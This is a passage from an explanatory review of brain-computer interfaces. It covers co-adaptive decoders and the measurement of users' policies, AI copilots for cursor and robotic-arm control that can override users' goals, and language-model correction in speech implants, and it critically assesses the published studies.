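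The higher penalty first lowers the best decoder weight for the user's current activity to 0.97, which leaves the cursor at 0.96. The user pushes a little harder to make up the difference, which lowers the best weight again, and this repeats until the weight settles at 0.70 and the user's activity at 1.40. Someone watching only the cursor would see it land 1% shorter than before and miss that the user's cost has doubled.

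The two costs share an error term, and each penalty depends only on one side's choice. The sum of the error and both penalties therefore falls whenever either side lowers its own cost. Game theorists call this a potential game, which is much easier to analyze. The setup also makes the optimistic assumption that the two costs conflict only over how to divide the work between the user and the decoder.

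The penalties also limit where the user and decoder can settle in the model. Without them, a weight of 1 with activity of 1 is exactly as good as a weight of 0.1 with activity of 10. Even with penalties, there is a second working equilibrium in which both numbers are negative, because the user pushes the opposite way and the decoder reverses it. The researchers therefore tested two sets of starting weights, one positive and one negative. The choice had no detectable effect on tracking and only a slight effect on how users and decoders ended up paired. Madduri suggests that people probably favour some strategies regardless of where the decoder starts.

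Engineers had modelled the user and decoder as two learners before. In 2013, Merel, Fox and colleagues, in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, simulated a user and a decoder that each kept estimating the other and adjusting to it. They had to penalise strong neural signals because the simulated user would otherwise have reduced the error by making the signals ever larger. Their main proposal was a decoder that predicts the user's next adjustment and adapts to it in advance, which improved learning in the simulations. During training, they treated the displayed target as the user's intention. A 2015 follow-up, *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested this approach with four people, using simulated neural activity. In 2021, Madduri, Burden and Orsborn published the potential-game model that the Washington experiment is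 based on.

### When both sides correct the same error

A decoder can learn too fast even if each update improves its performance on the data that produced it. For example, if we ignore the penalties and set *E* to 1 and *D* to 0.9, the cursor stops 10% short. If the user alone corrects this, he raises *E* to 1.11 and the cursor lands on the target. If the decoder also makes a full correction at the same time, *D* rises to 1 and the cursor overshoots by 11%. Both then correct the overshoot, which returns *E* to 1 and *D* to 0.9, and the cycle repeats forever. If each had corrected only half the error, the cursor would have landed within 0.3% of the target.

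So how fast a decoder can safely learn depends on how fast its user is learning. In Madduri's analysis of the case without penalties, the sum of the two learning rates has to stay below a limit. In the penalised case that the thesis solves, with both penalties at 0.5, the interaction happens to vanish and each rate has its own limit. The general lesson about matching the two rates therefore applies more to some settings of the model than to others.

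With the slow decoder, participants tracked the target better and improved more between the first and last 30 seconds of a trial. Their muscular strategies seemed to change less with the fast decoder. Madduri interprets this as a sign that the fast decoder changed before users could adapt to it.

That may be right, but the thesis also mentions a simpler explanation. Each update estimates 128 weights from 20 seconds of noisy muscle activity. The slow decoder averages over several such estimates, while the fast one mostly follows the latest. Averaging would help even if the user learned nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the same decoders on a simulated user who never adapts and see how much of the difference remains.

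The result also doesn't mean that slower adaptation is always better. In pilot tests with *α* set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, only the fastest decoder harmed control, and the other two did not differ significantly. Madduri notes that many of the best decoders for brain implants adapt rapidly, perhaps because their users have more experience or because people learn to control brain signals at a different pace.

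There is stronger evidence that participants were learning. They did better in the second half of the session than in the first, under the same eight conditions. Because the decoder went back to its starting weights before every trial, the improvement must have come from the participants, though some of it may be familiarity with the tracking task.

### How a designer's setting changed the user's behaviour

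The researchers estimated each user's control policy, or "encoder", which is the rule by which the user turned what he saw into muscle activity. For each 20-second stretch, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in position and velocity. They then fed the predicted muscle signals through the decoder. The result matched the cursor's real movements fairly well, with an average R² of 0.72 for position and 0.75 for velocity. With the muscle signals shuffled in time, the R² values were below zero.

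The higher penalty necessarily made the decoder weights smaller, and the fitted policies grew larger. People apparently produced more muscle activity for the same situation on the screen, as the model predicts. Tracking accuracy did not differ significantly, but the researchers had chosen two penalties that they expected to leave accuracy unchanged. The result therefore shows that effort can shift without a loss of accuracy, but not that it usually does.

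Participants also compensated for changes in the decoder less exactly than in the worked example. When the decoder became more sensitive, they did not reduce their activity enough to offset it, so the cursor moved faster on average. Madduri sorts them by eye into three rough groups. Some reduced their activity and kept the speed about the same, some kept working as hard and went faster, and some did a bit of both. Some users seem to have cared about speed, although the assumed cost function does not include it.

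This effect is small and was found in a laboratory task, but it gives a designer a way to influence a user. Participants saw a target and a cursor and had no control over *λ*. If the cursor was sluggish, they could only work harder or let it be slow. But T15 can set his cursor's speed himself, so he has some control over a similar trade-off.

Whether the influence is welcome depends on what the device is for. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that Sam Burden, one of the senior authors, sees a use in rehabilitation, where an interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction. A patient who has agreed to exercise may want that, but someone who tires easily and only wants to write an email would not. A score based on tracking error would not reveal the unwanted muscle activity, so a developer would have to compare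 muscle activity across settings or ask people how tired they are.

The same question will come up outside medicine. Gillam reports that Meta Reality Labs Research and the US National Science Foundation funded the study, and that Amy Orsborn, the other senior author, is a scientific adviser to Meta Reality Labs. Meta already makes a wristband that reads muscle signals to control other devices. Burden describes the group's approach as "making devices that adapt to you", which is true of the decoder. The study's more interesting result is that people also adapt to the device, in ways its designers can choose.

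Later work from the same laboratory adds more terms to the decoder's cost function, each of them another choice that someone makes on the user's behalf. In *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning*, Li (2026) had seven participants track a target while also making discrete selections, with penalties meant to keep the two kinds of control from interfering with each other.

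### Can the data show what the user wants?

The model assigns the user an objective, and the experiment partly supports the model's predictions. But Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that the experiment has not established what users are trying to do. A quantity is identifiable if the kind of data collected could, in principle, determine its value. Waggoner claims that the user's policy is not identifiable from this experiment, because the regression reflects the joint behaviour of user and decoder.

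The fitted policy depends partly on which situations the user meets, and the decoder affects which ones he meets. Suppose a man's muscle activity grows with the square root of the cursor's error, so that he produces 1 unit when the error is 1 cm and 2 units when it is 4 cm. With a good decoder, most of his errors are around 1 cm, and fitting a straight line through zero gives about 1 unit per centimetre. With a poor decoder, most are around 4 cm, and the same fit gives about half a unit per centimetre. The fitted policy changes even though he follows the same rule throughout.

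This example depends on the user's response being curved. If it were a straight line with independent noise, the regression would be right on average, whatever errors he encountered. People respond with a delay and not quite linearly, so the worry is reasonable, but the size of the distortion in this experiment is an open question.

Waggoner's formal proof concerns the opposite mistake, in which a user who is changing looks as though he isn't. The proof compares two users. The first always follows the same linear policy, *E\**. The second follows *E\** plus a deviation that varies over time, chosen so that within each window

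$$\sum_s u_s x_s^{\top} = E^{*} \sum_s x_s x_s^{\top}$$

where *x* is what the user sees and *u* his muscle activity. A regression uses the data only through these two sums, so it returns *E\** for both users. In one dimension, imagine someone who responds with 0.8 units per centimetre for the first ten seconds of a window and 1.2 for the next ten. If the errors in the two halves are similar in size, the fit gives 1.0, the same as for someone who never changed. A deviation can also hide in a direction that the cursor never explores during the window.

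The proof therefore shows that the method can miss adaptation. The claim that the method can also report adaptation that never happened would be more damaging to the study, but it rests on the informal argument about situations. Neither problem affects the improvement in the second half of the session, which does not depend on the regression. The reported shift in effort does depend on it, since Madduri measures a user's effort by the size of the fitted policy. Average muscle activity under each penalty would measure effort more directly.

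Even a perfect estimate of the policy would leave the user's objective uncertain. In the worked example, a user with an effort penalty of 0.01 faces a decoder weight of 0.70 and settles on activity of 1.40. A user who cares only about getting the cursor on the target would settle on 1/0.70, or 1.43. Any realistic amount of noise would make the two users indistinguishable. Both also increase their activity when the decoder becomes less sensitive, so the trade-off in the experiment is weak evidence that users were minimising effort.

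Waggoner accepts that the experiment shows how decoder settings affect the joint system, and objects only to reading the results as facts about the user alone. Madduri found that the trade-off was inexact and that the starting weights hardly mattered, and makes a related concession in the thesis that users' real costs may differ from the assumed ones.

### Random probes as an audit

Waggoner's first remedy is to add small random changes to the decoder while the person is using it:

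$$\tilde{D}_t = D_t + \delta_t$$

The changes *δ* are random, so they don't depend on anything the user has done. If a probe nudges the cursor half a centimetre to the left, neither his strategy nor the decoder's training caused that error, and his muscles' reaction shows how he responds to errors of that kind. Researchers can repeat similar probes before and after a decoder update. If the reactions stay the same, his policy probably hasn't changed, even if the ordinary regression has shifted.

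Larger changes to the decoder could reveal something about the user's objectives. If the decoder weight in the worked example is set to 0.1, the user who minds effort produces activity of 5, while the one who doesn't produces 10. At a weight of 0.70, the two were indistinguishable. The decoder would probably never have reached 0.1 by itself, so someone has to set it there.

This could make probes useful for auditing a device as well as for research. An auditor could measure whether an update had made users work harder, or had changed how strongly they correct the cursor, without relying on the developer's model of what users want. But a probe works by making the device depart slightly from the user's commands. That is harmless in a tracking game but less so in a wheelchair, and people should know about it beforehand. Probes of this form also do almost nothing while the user is at rest, because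 they change the decoder's weights, which multiply the user's signal. Nudging the cursor directly would avoid this.

The other remedies are to fit a model of the user's hidden state that limits how that state can change, and to run longer experiments with fewer decoder resets to distinguish lasting adaptation from brief adjustments.

Madduri cites 2023 work by Chasnov and colleagues, in which an interface steers people toward different equilibria by measuring their actions, without estimating their cost functions. So a designer can apparently change what users do without knowing what they want, but must know what they want to check that the interface serves them well.

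### Learning the objective from the user

All the decoders in this experiment learned from a known target. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* points out that decoder adaptation may not be feasible when the user's goal is unclear. One option is to infer the goal from other behavior, such as gaze. Madduri's colleague Amber Chou has led work on a muscle interface that retrains on where the person is looking, which could work for unstructured tasks such as drawing or scrolling. Gaze doesn't always reveal the goal, since people also look at things they don't want to click. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* uses no target and, in simulations, adapts the interface to make control more efficient.

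Another approach is to let users judge the output. In *X2T* (2021), Gao, Reddy and colleagues trained a typing interface on its users' backspaces. A backspace indicates that the interface chose the wrong word or character, so their algorithm learns to predict which choices users will delete and avoids them. Twelve people tested it by looking at the words they wanted, and one person tried it with electrodes on the surface of the brain. With training, the interface outperformed the fixed version it started from.

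The designers no longer have to assume which word the user meant, but they must assume that he wanted any word he doesn't delete. A user who is tired or finds deleting slow may accept a word that is only good enough, and the interface then learns to offer it again. Clicks that serve as their own labels have the same problem, although here the user has an easy way to reject a word.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan went further in *First Contact* (2022) and trained interfaces without labels, feedback or any knowledge of the task. They reasoned that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive, so they trained the interface to maximize the mutual information between the user's commands and what happens next on the device. This measures how well a command predicts its result. Across 540,000 recorded examples from typing, games and simulated robots, the score had an average rank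 correlation of 0.43 with how well people did at their tasks. In a test with 12 participants using a computer mouse whose movements the researchers had distorted, the method learned a usable cursor interface from scratch in under half an hour.

A correlation of 0.43 is useful, but many interfaces could still score well and serve people badly. The score rewards a reliable link between command and result but doesn't measure whether the user likes the result. For example, an interface that reversed left and right would score as well as a normal one if its user had grown used to it.

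## An AI copilot for a cursor and a robotic arm

Once the decoders described so far are running, only the user's signals steer the device. In shared control, an AI copilot infers what the user is probably trying to do and helps him do it, so the device's movement depends on both his command and the copilot's inference.

Jonathan Kao's laboratory at UCLA built one copilot for a cursor and another for a robotic arm, and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the methods at length in the preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. The participants were three people without a disability and a man, known as S2, who was paralysed from the waist down by a spinal cord injury.

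### Four commands from the scalp

Each participant wore a cap of 64 electrodes that recorded electroencephalography (EEG), the brain's electrical activity as it reaches the scalp. This avoids implant surgery, but the signal is much noisier than one from electrodes inside the brain, so the researchers limited the decoder to distinguishing four actions. S2 attempted to move his left leg to go left, his right leg to go right and both legs to go up, and he kept still to go down. The other participants actually moved their hands or feet.

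A neural network extracts features of these actions from the EEG, and a ReFIT-like Kalman filter turns the features into a velocity. The network stays fixed while the filter keeps adapting. The filter's training labels allow for some ambiguity about what the user meant. If the target is up and to the right, the user could sensibly command either "up" or "right", so the label splits the probability between them, for example 0.7 for up and 0.3 for right.

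EEG also picks up eye movements, and people look where they want the cursor to go. A decoder could therefore have learned to read gaze instead of attempted movement. To prevent this, the researchers trained the network on a task in which the prompt "left leg" might appear at the upper right of the screen, so gaze direction did not help identify the command. Afterwards, they could not recover the prompt's position from the network's features better than chance.

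The decoder doesn't work for everyone. The researchers tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each and did not continue, because their EEG did not distinguish the leg commands well enough. They did not search for other commands that might have worked. They also left out a day when S2 had severe phantom pain and they could not train a good decoder for him.

### Nine targets that attract the cursor

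The cursor task has eight targets in a ring, about 8 cm from the centre. One of them lights up, and the participant has 24 seconds to move the cursor to it and hold it there for half a second. After each target, he returns the cursor to a ninth one in the centre.

The copilot is a neural network that receives the cursor's position and decoded velocity. It doesn't receive the EEG or the identity of the lit target, but it has the positions of all nine. Twenty times a second it gives each target a "charge" between 0 and 1, according to how the cursor has moved so far in the trial. Each charged target attracts the cursor, and the sum of the attractions is the copilot's velocity. The software adds this to the user's decoded velocity:

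$$v = 0.6\,v_{\text{user}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{copilot}}$$

Lee and colleagues trained the copilot by trial and error on a simulated user, rewarding it whenever the cursor moved closer to the correct target. The simulated user always intended to go straight to the target but, like real EEG users, was slow to change direction and often strayed somewhat. The copilot's objective is therefore to get the cursor to the assigned target quickly, and nothing in the reward discourages it from overriding the user.

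With the copilot, S2 hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute, and the other participants hit 2.1 times as many. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* also reports these published figures. The preprint's figures were slightly higher, at 4.3 and 2.3.

Most of the gain came near the target. Without the copilot, participants often slid off the target after first touching it and had to come back. The copilot cut the median time between first touching the target and finally settling on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. It also made the cursor's paths straighter, but participants did not first reach the target significantly sooner.

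### An arm that treats nearness as a choice

With the second copilot, the user steers the arm himself. As he moves it above a table, a camera with object-recognition software finds the blocks he could pick up and the crosses where he could put them down. When the arm comes within 2.54 cm of a block, it automatically picks the block up. It puts the block down when it comes that close to a free cross.

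So the user needs no separate command for grasping, which would be one more thing to decode from a poor signal. In the comparison condition, he had to keep the arm within a 6 cm radius for four seconds to trigger a grasp or a release, and the camera did not correct its aim. Each trial required him to move one block to one cross, with 40 seconds of movement for each half of the job. The supplement to the published study gives the number of successful trials:

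| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| S2 (paralysed) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a harder task, participants moved four randomly placed blocks to four randomly placed crosses in a set order. S2 ended with 93% of the blocks in the right place, and the others with all of them. He did much better than in the simpler task, where a wrong block made the trial a failure and he succeeded in 10 out of 32, probably because he could now put a wrong block back and try again.

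UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that S2 completed the arm task in about six and a half minutes with AI and could not complete it without. The supplement lists seven of his attempts at the four-block task, all with the copilot. The claim that he could not do it unaided seems to rest on the simpler task, in which he never moved a block without help. That inference is reasonable, though the comparison is with only one, rather demanding, way of triggering a grasp.

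Because the grasp is automatic, the arm will pick up a block that the user only wanted to pass over. The researchers kept the scattered blocks about 5 cm apart, so the trigger zones of neighbouring blocks could touch, and someone who wanted the far block might have to steer around the near one.

In four of S2's seven attempts, the researchers used a rule based on the direction of movement as well as distance. This was meant to infer his goal more accurately, but twice the arm failed to release a block over a cross he had reached, which delayed him by 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once it skipped the correct block and picked up a wrong one. The other three attempts used distance alone, a rule that requires less inference about what the user wants and is easier for him to predict.

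### When the wanted object is not on the list

Many shared-control systems combine the two commands by blending. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, give the usual formula:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{copilot}}$$

The weight *α* normally rises as the copilot becomes more confident about the goal. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the copilot does.

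Suppose a man wants his phone, which is to the left of the robot's hand. The copilot's list of objects he might want doesn't include the phone, and the nearest object on the list is a mug to the right. Let −1 be full speed left and +1 full speed right, and let *α* be 0.6. If he commands full speed left while the copilot commands full speed right, the arm's velocity is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) = +0.2, so it moves right, toward the mug.

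| His command | Arm's velocity |
|---|---|
| Full left | +0.2 |
| None | +0.6 |
| Full right | +1.0 |

His signal still affects the output, so he has some causal control. But nothing he can do on this axis takes the arm to the phone. Even if he pushes left as hard as he can, the arm still reaches the mug, though it takes three times as long as when he rests.

At full effort, he can reverse the arm's direction only if *α* is below 0.5. If his decoded command has strength *s* instead of 1, the arm follows the copilot whenever *α* is above *s*/(1 + *s*), which is one third at half strength. So people with weak or noisy signals, who need the most help, are also the least able to overrule the copilot.

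The user may be able to lower *α* by resisting. In Belsare and colleagues' system, the copilot's confidence in an object depends on how close the hand is to it (with a weight of 0.7) and how well the user's command agrees with moving toward it (0.3). Right beside the mug, the score is 1.0 if the user pushes toward it and 0.4 if the user pushes away. The designers choose the curve that converts confidence into *α*, and that curve determines whether 0.4 is low enough to give the user back control. They cap *α* at 0.8 so that the user always has some control, but at 0.8 the arm would still move toward the copilot's goal at 0.6 of full speed if the user resisted with full force.

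This is a known failure. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) states the usual assumption that the user's goal belongs to a discrete set of possible goals. An object missing from the set has a prior probability of zero, and by Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise it. Since the probabilities of the known goals must sum to one, every movement toward the phone counts as evidence for whichever known object fits it best, however poorly. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) shows the result with a real robot. The user steered toward a drawer, but the robot's list contained only a notepad and some tape. The robot inferred with high confidence that he wanted the notepad beside the drawer, and the two ended in deadlock.

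A change of mind can have the same effect even when every object is on the list. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) simulated users who headed for one coffee cup and then wanted another. If the robot had already assigned a high probability to the first cup, users could no longer move away from it, because their input now made only fine adjustments to the grasp. The researchers fixed this by training the robot so that some inputs could still redirect it to another goal.

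### Ways to give control back

One remedy is to improve the list of possible goals. Belsare and colleagues put a camera on the robot's wrist and add any object it detects to the list. They tested this on 18 people who used a joystick. It did about as well as a system given a perfect list in advance, and most participants preferred it when the other system's list was wrong or incomplete. But detecting an object doesn't reveal what the man wants to do. He may want to push the mug aside or point at the window.

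Another remedy is for the copilot to withdraw when none of its guesses fits. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the robot estimates how well each known goal explains the user's input, and leaves the user in full control if even the best explanation is poor. When a user's path to an unknown goal passed near a known one, ordinary blending pulled the user toward the known one, but this method did not. The method may be harder to use with EEG, because a noisy command also fits every goal badly, so the copilot might withdraw just when the user needs it.

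Kao's laboratory has proposed an alternative to constant blending. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) let the copilot replace the user's action only if the copilot's action would be better for every possible goal. In a car, such a copilot might prevent a crash but not choose the destination. In a simple spacecraft-landing game, human players reported more autonomy with this method than with an always-active copilot.

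In the phone example, the rule works if the list contains anything on the left, because moving right would then be worse for at least one goal and the copilot would not intervene. If the mug is the only object on the list, moving right is better for every listed goal, so the copilot would replace his command entirely, which is worse than blending. This method therefore also depends on the list, though a rough list may be enough.

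### Could the UCLA participants overrule the copilot?

In the cursor copilot, unlike in the general formula, the user's command keeps a weight of 0.6 however confident the copilot is. If the user commands a velocity of −1 and the copilot +1, the result is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.3, so the cursor moves in the user's direction. But the copilot's speed depends on the charges, and if it is more than twice the user's, the cursor moves in the copilot's direction.

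Lee and colleagues seem to think that a copilot pulling toward the wrong target would usually keep the user from reaching the right one. They write that the copilot must have inferred the right goal on every successful trial, because otherwise the cursor would never have reached it. This argument may be too strong, since the copilot could have guessed wrongly at first and then corrected its guess in response to the user's movements. They did not test the claim by deliberately making the copilot pull toward a wrong target.

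With the robotic arm, the user has full control of the steering until he enters a trigger zone, where the copilot takes full control of the grasp. The blending formula therefore doesn't apply. He can undo the grasp by returning the block to where it came from, and the arm then can't start another action for five seconds.

The participant had no command for refusing help in either case. All four commands were directions, and for S2 even keeping still meant "down". A joystick user can at least let go to show that he wants nothing.

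### What the success rate measures

The experimenters chose every goal and indicated it to the participant with a light or a written instruction. The software then scored him on whether he reached it. Scoring him against assigned goals avoids the circularity of scoring clicks in free use.

But the cursor's success rate is a weak test of whether the copilot follows the user. Only the lit target could end a trial, so the only penalty for resting on a wrong one was lost time. A copilot could ignore the user and visit all eight targets in turn, stopping for half a second at each. At the decoder's top speed of 5.84 cm per second, this would take about 13 seconds, so the copilot would succeed on every trial within the 24-second limit. It would reach a randomly chosen target in about 7 seconds on average.

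The real copilot clearly did better than a tour of the targets, which would have made the cursor's paths much longer, because the paths became straighter. Only the user's movements distinguished the targets, so the copilot must have been using his signal to choose between them. The straighter paths are therefore better evidence than the success rate that it served the participants' goals. In ordinary computer use, though, resting on the wrong button for half a second might select it, and this task would not have counted that as an error.

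The arm task was stricter, since picking up a wrong block counted as an error. It still used only goals the copilot had been programmed to recognise. With the copilot on, a participant could put a block down only on a cross or back where it came from.

The study measured speed, accuracy and the path taken. It did not measure participants' sense of agency, count how often the copilot acted against their commands, or test goals they had chosen themselves. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that shared control can reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them, and suggest the selective method from McMahan and colleagues as a possible answer. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists unknown targets and changing surroundings as problems for future research.

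Eduardo Fernández, who directs the bioengineering institute at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, was broadly favourable. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, he said that the copilot reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user. He also called the study a preliminary proof of concept, with a single patient, no control group and tasks that were not designed to resemble daily life. Those limitations weaken his claim about effort and control. The researchers also didn't measure mental effort, and because they assigned the goals, the study doesn't show whether the user kept control.

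### Guessing a choice from the screen

The cursor copilot chooses among nine identical circles, all equally likely to be the target, but on real screens some choices are more likely than others. Shiinoki, Iwama and Ushiba used this difference in *Human intention inference with a large language model can enhance brain-computer interface control* (2025). They gave a language model the user's brain and eye signals and a description of what was on the screen, and had it infer whether he intended to select posts on a social network. Unlike the UCLA group, they used eye movements deliberately.

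The model was right 79% of the time on average for 11 of the 20 participants. The average excludes the other nine because their brain signals did not respond well enough. When the researchers removed parts of the input, they found that the screen context, the combination of signals and the model's background knowledge all affected accuracy.

That makes the 79% hard to interpret, because it depends on both the participant's signals and knowledge of what people generally do. That knowledge helps him when he makes a typical choice and hinders him when he doesn't, and an average over both cases hides the difference. A more informative test would keep the screen the same, have the participant choose an unlikely post, and measure how often the model still identified it.

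### Restoring goals or replacing control

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, argue that AI should have a larger role in BCIs. They want BCIs to develop into "brain-agent collaboration", in which an AI agent built on a language model infers what the user wants and helps to bring it about, instead of passively processing signals.

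In terms of Pacherie's levels of intention, the case for this is that people mostly care about the upper ones. A man who wants a drink wants the cup at his mouth and has no particular wish about the angle of the robot's wrist. Lee and colleagues similarly note that once a goal is known, the movements toward it are often stereotyped. Without assistance, S2 succeeded in 0 of 32 attempts, so the copilot had little effective control to take away. Sangjoon Lee, one of the study's lead authors, says in Hart (2025), *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, that such a system could "restore a level of autonomy" that paralysed people have not had.

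The objection is that the copilot serves the goals it can recognise. If it is usually right, the user gets what he wants most of the time and may stop trying for anything else. Chen and colleagues discuss a related worry that users would have to watch constantly for plausible mistakes and would become supervisors of the machine. They reply that the copilot can show how confident it is, ask when a signal is ambiguous and learn from corrections. These features are sensible, but each requires the user to respond through the same limited neural signal that made the copilot necessary. Without the copilot, S2 took a median of about ten seconds to reach a target, even when the targets were larger, so he could not answer many questions.

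*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how well goal-level control can follow a neural signal and how much of the movement it leaves to the machine. The researchers reduced a brief stretch of recorded activity from monkeys' motor cortex to a code for the intended direction and gave it once to a simulated robot arm, which did everything else using its cameras and joint sensors. With the richest form of the code, the arm completed 81% of its grasps over 132 scenes. To test directly whether the arm was following the signal rather than predicting the target, the researchers kept the scene the same and swapped in the signal for a different direction, and the arm went for a different object.

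But the system decodes the signal only once. Li and colleagues point out that the robot can smoothly carry out every movement toward a wrong target for the whole episode, and the user has no way to change the target. With continuous control, the user could have corrected the error along the way. The monkeys were not controlling the arm live, so the experiment could not show what someone would do if they saw it reach for the wrong thing.

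It would be wrong to treat the two positions as a choice between more and less assistance.

A copilot can do nearly all of the movement and still serve the user if his signal selects the goal and he can undo that selection. The UCLA results support the first condition for goals on the list, but the study did not test whether he could undo a selection.

Testing it would not be difficult. S2 can speak and use his hands, so he could write down which block he wanted before each trial, sometimes change his mind halfway, and press a button whenever the arm acted against his wishes. Many of the people who most need such an arm have no separate way to communicate like that, so they would have to refuse help through the decoder as well.

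## Speech implants that complete sentences with a language model

A speech implant also combines the user's signal with a guess about what he wants to say. The guess comes from a language model, which uses a large amount of text written by other people to estimate how probable a sequence of words is. This usually corrects errors in a noisy signal. But when the guess is wrong, the output can still be an ordinary English sentence, so a listener may be unable to tell that the user meant something else.

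T15 relies on such a system for his job and much of his conversation. He also used the implant to write his part of *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, which he published with Card under his real name, Casey Harrell.

### From attempted speech to a sentence

T15's speech decoder uses the same electrodes as his cursor. When he tries to speak, Card and colleagues' neural network converts the recorded activity every 80 milliseconds into probabilities for 41 options: 39 English phonemes (distinct sounds such as "m" or "ee"), silence, and a "blank" for moments when no new sound begins. The blank lets the network learn from whole sentences without anyone marking when each sound started.

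The software then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for sequences that fit the sounds. An n-gram model, which estimates each word's probability from the few words before it, guides the search. T15 sees words appear as he speaks. When he finishes, the software repeats the search with a fuller n-gram model, and a large language model, OPT 6.7B, rescores the best candidates. This takes a median of about 1.8 seconds, and the final sentence may differ from the words he saw as he spoke.

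Rescoring is a fairly conservative use of a large language model, because the model can only choose among sentences that the search has already matched to the neural signal. Some other systems have the language model write the sentence, which leaves more room for the meaning to change.

The parts of this pipeline have different objectives. Card and colleagues trained the neural network to give high probability to the phonemes of sentences that T15 had read from a screen or confirmed as correct. The language models learned to predict general text, almost none of which relates to him.

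### When a common word beats a rare name

Speech recognition software usually combines the two sources by adding logarithms. For a candidate sentence *W*:

$$\text{score}(W) = \log P(\text{signal} \mid W) + \lambda \log P_{\text{LM}}(W)$$

The first term measures how well the sentence explains the neural signal. In practice, engineers approximate it with the network's phoneme probabilities. The second term is the language model's prior. Engineers choose the weight *λ*, typically the value that gives the fewest errors on a set of test sentences. With *λ* at 1, the formula is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form.

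Suppose a user tries to say "I'm waiting for Marnie". The name sounds like "money", but the neural signal is three times as probable under "Marnie" as under "money". The language model rates "money" as 20 times as probable in this sentence. With the language model's weight *λ* at 1, the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of "money", so the decoder prints "money" with a confidence of about 87%. Halving *λ* reduces the language model's preference to about 4.5 to 1, and the decoder still prints "money", with 60% confidence. It prints "Marnie" only if *λ* is below about 0.37.

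Repeating the sentence may not help if the software decodes each attempt separately, because it will probably print "money" again. If it pooled the attempts, three independent ones at 3 to 1 would combine to 27 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior.

Lowering *λ* would help with "Marnie", but the same prior also corrects errors when the user says "money" and noise makes it look like "Marnie". Most people say "money" more often, so a lower weight could easily cause more errors than it prevents. The best weight on average is therefore bad for some sentences, which tend to be those with unusual names, private jokes or dialect words. A language model trained on the user's own messages would presumably assign "Marnie" a higher probability.

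The language model cannot produce a name outside its vocabulary, just as the copilot could not pick the phone that was missing from its list. T15 can enter such words with an on-screen keyboard or by attempting to say the letters one at a time. He can set his cursor's speed and switch off the profanity filter, but the menu that Card and colleagues describe has no control for *λ*.

A strong prior can also serve the user's intention better than a faithful reading of the brain signal. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes Brain2Qwerty, a system from Meta that reconstructs typed sentences from brain activity, and reports that its language model sometimes corrected participants' typing errors. The motor command contained the error, but the participant had meant to type the correct word.

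### Accuracy in the laboratory and at home

In 2023, Willett and colleagues reported that a woman with ALS could communicate at 62 words per minute through an implant with a 125,000-word vocabulary, though about 24% of the words were wrong. A year later, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported that T15 reached 90.2% accuracy with the same size of vocabulary on his second day of use, and later sustained 97.5%. Card and colleagues report 99.2% accuracy with the current decoder.

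These figures come from copying tasks, in which the participant tries to say a sentence shown on a screen. In T15's tests, he was slower but more accurate when he used his voice (about 31 words per minute, with accuracy above 99%) than when he mouthed the words silently (about 50 words per minute, with 96.5% accuracy). He has switched to silent speech in daily life because it takes less effort.

Typing with an implant is slower than speaking with one, but accurate. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) decoded attempted finger movements on an imagined keyboard and used a 5-gram model to improve the sentences. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* gives a speed of 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

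At home there was no on-screen sentence to compare the output with, so Card and colleagues had T15 rate it himself. Of 183,060 sentences, produced at an average of 56 words per minute, he rated 53.3% as entirely correct. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* interprets each published score under its own test conditions instead of pooling the scores. The same caution applies here because T15 was judging whole sentences at home, while the 99.2% counts correct words in a copying task.

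Part of the gap arises because a sentence is perfect only if every word is correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, and at 99.2% accuracy per word, about 92% of sentences that long would be perfect. The observed share was far lower, at 53.3%, partly because many of the sentences predate the current decoder and he often used silent speech. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in free conversation was not consistently as high as in the tests.

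The published examples show how hard the errors are to notice. T15 marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one word wrong, but a reader could not tell which word, or even that there was an error.

### What the language stages add

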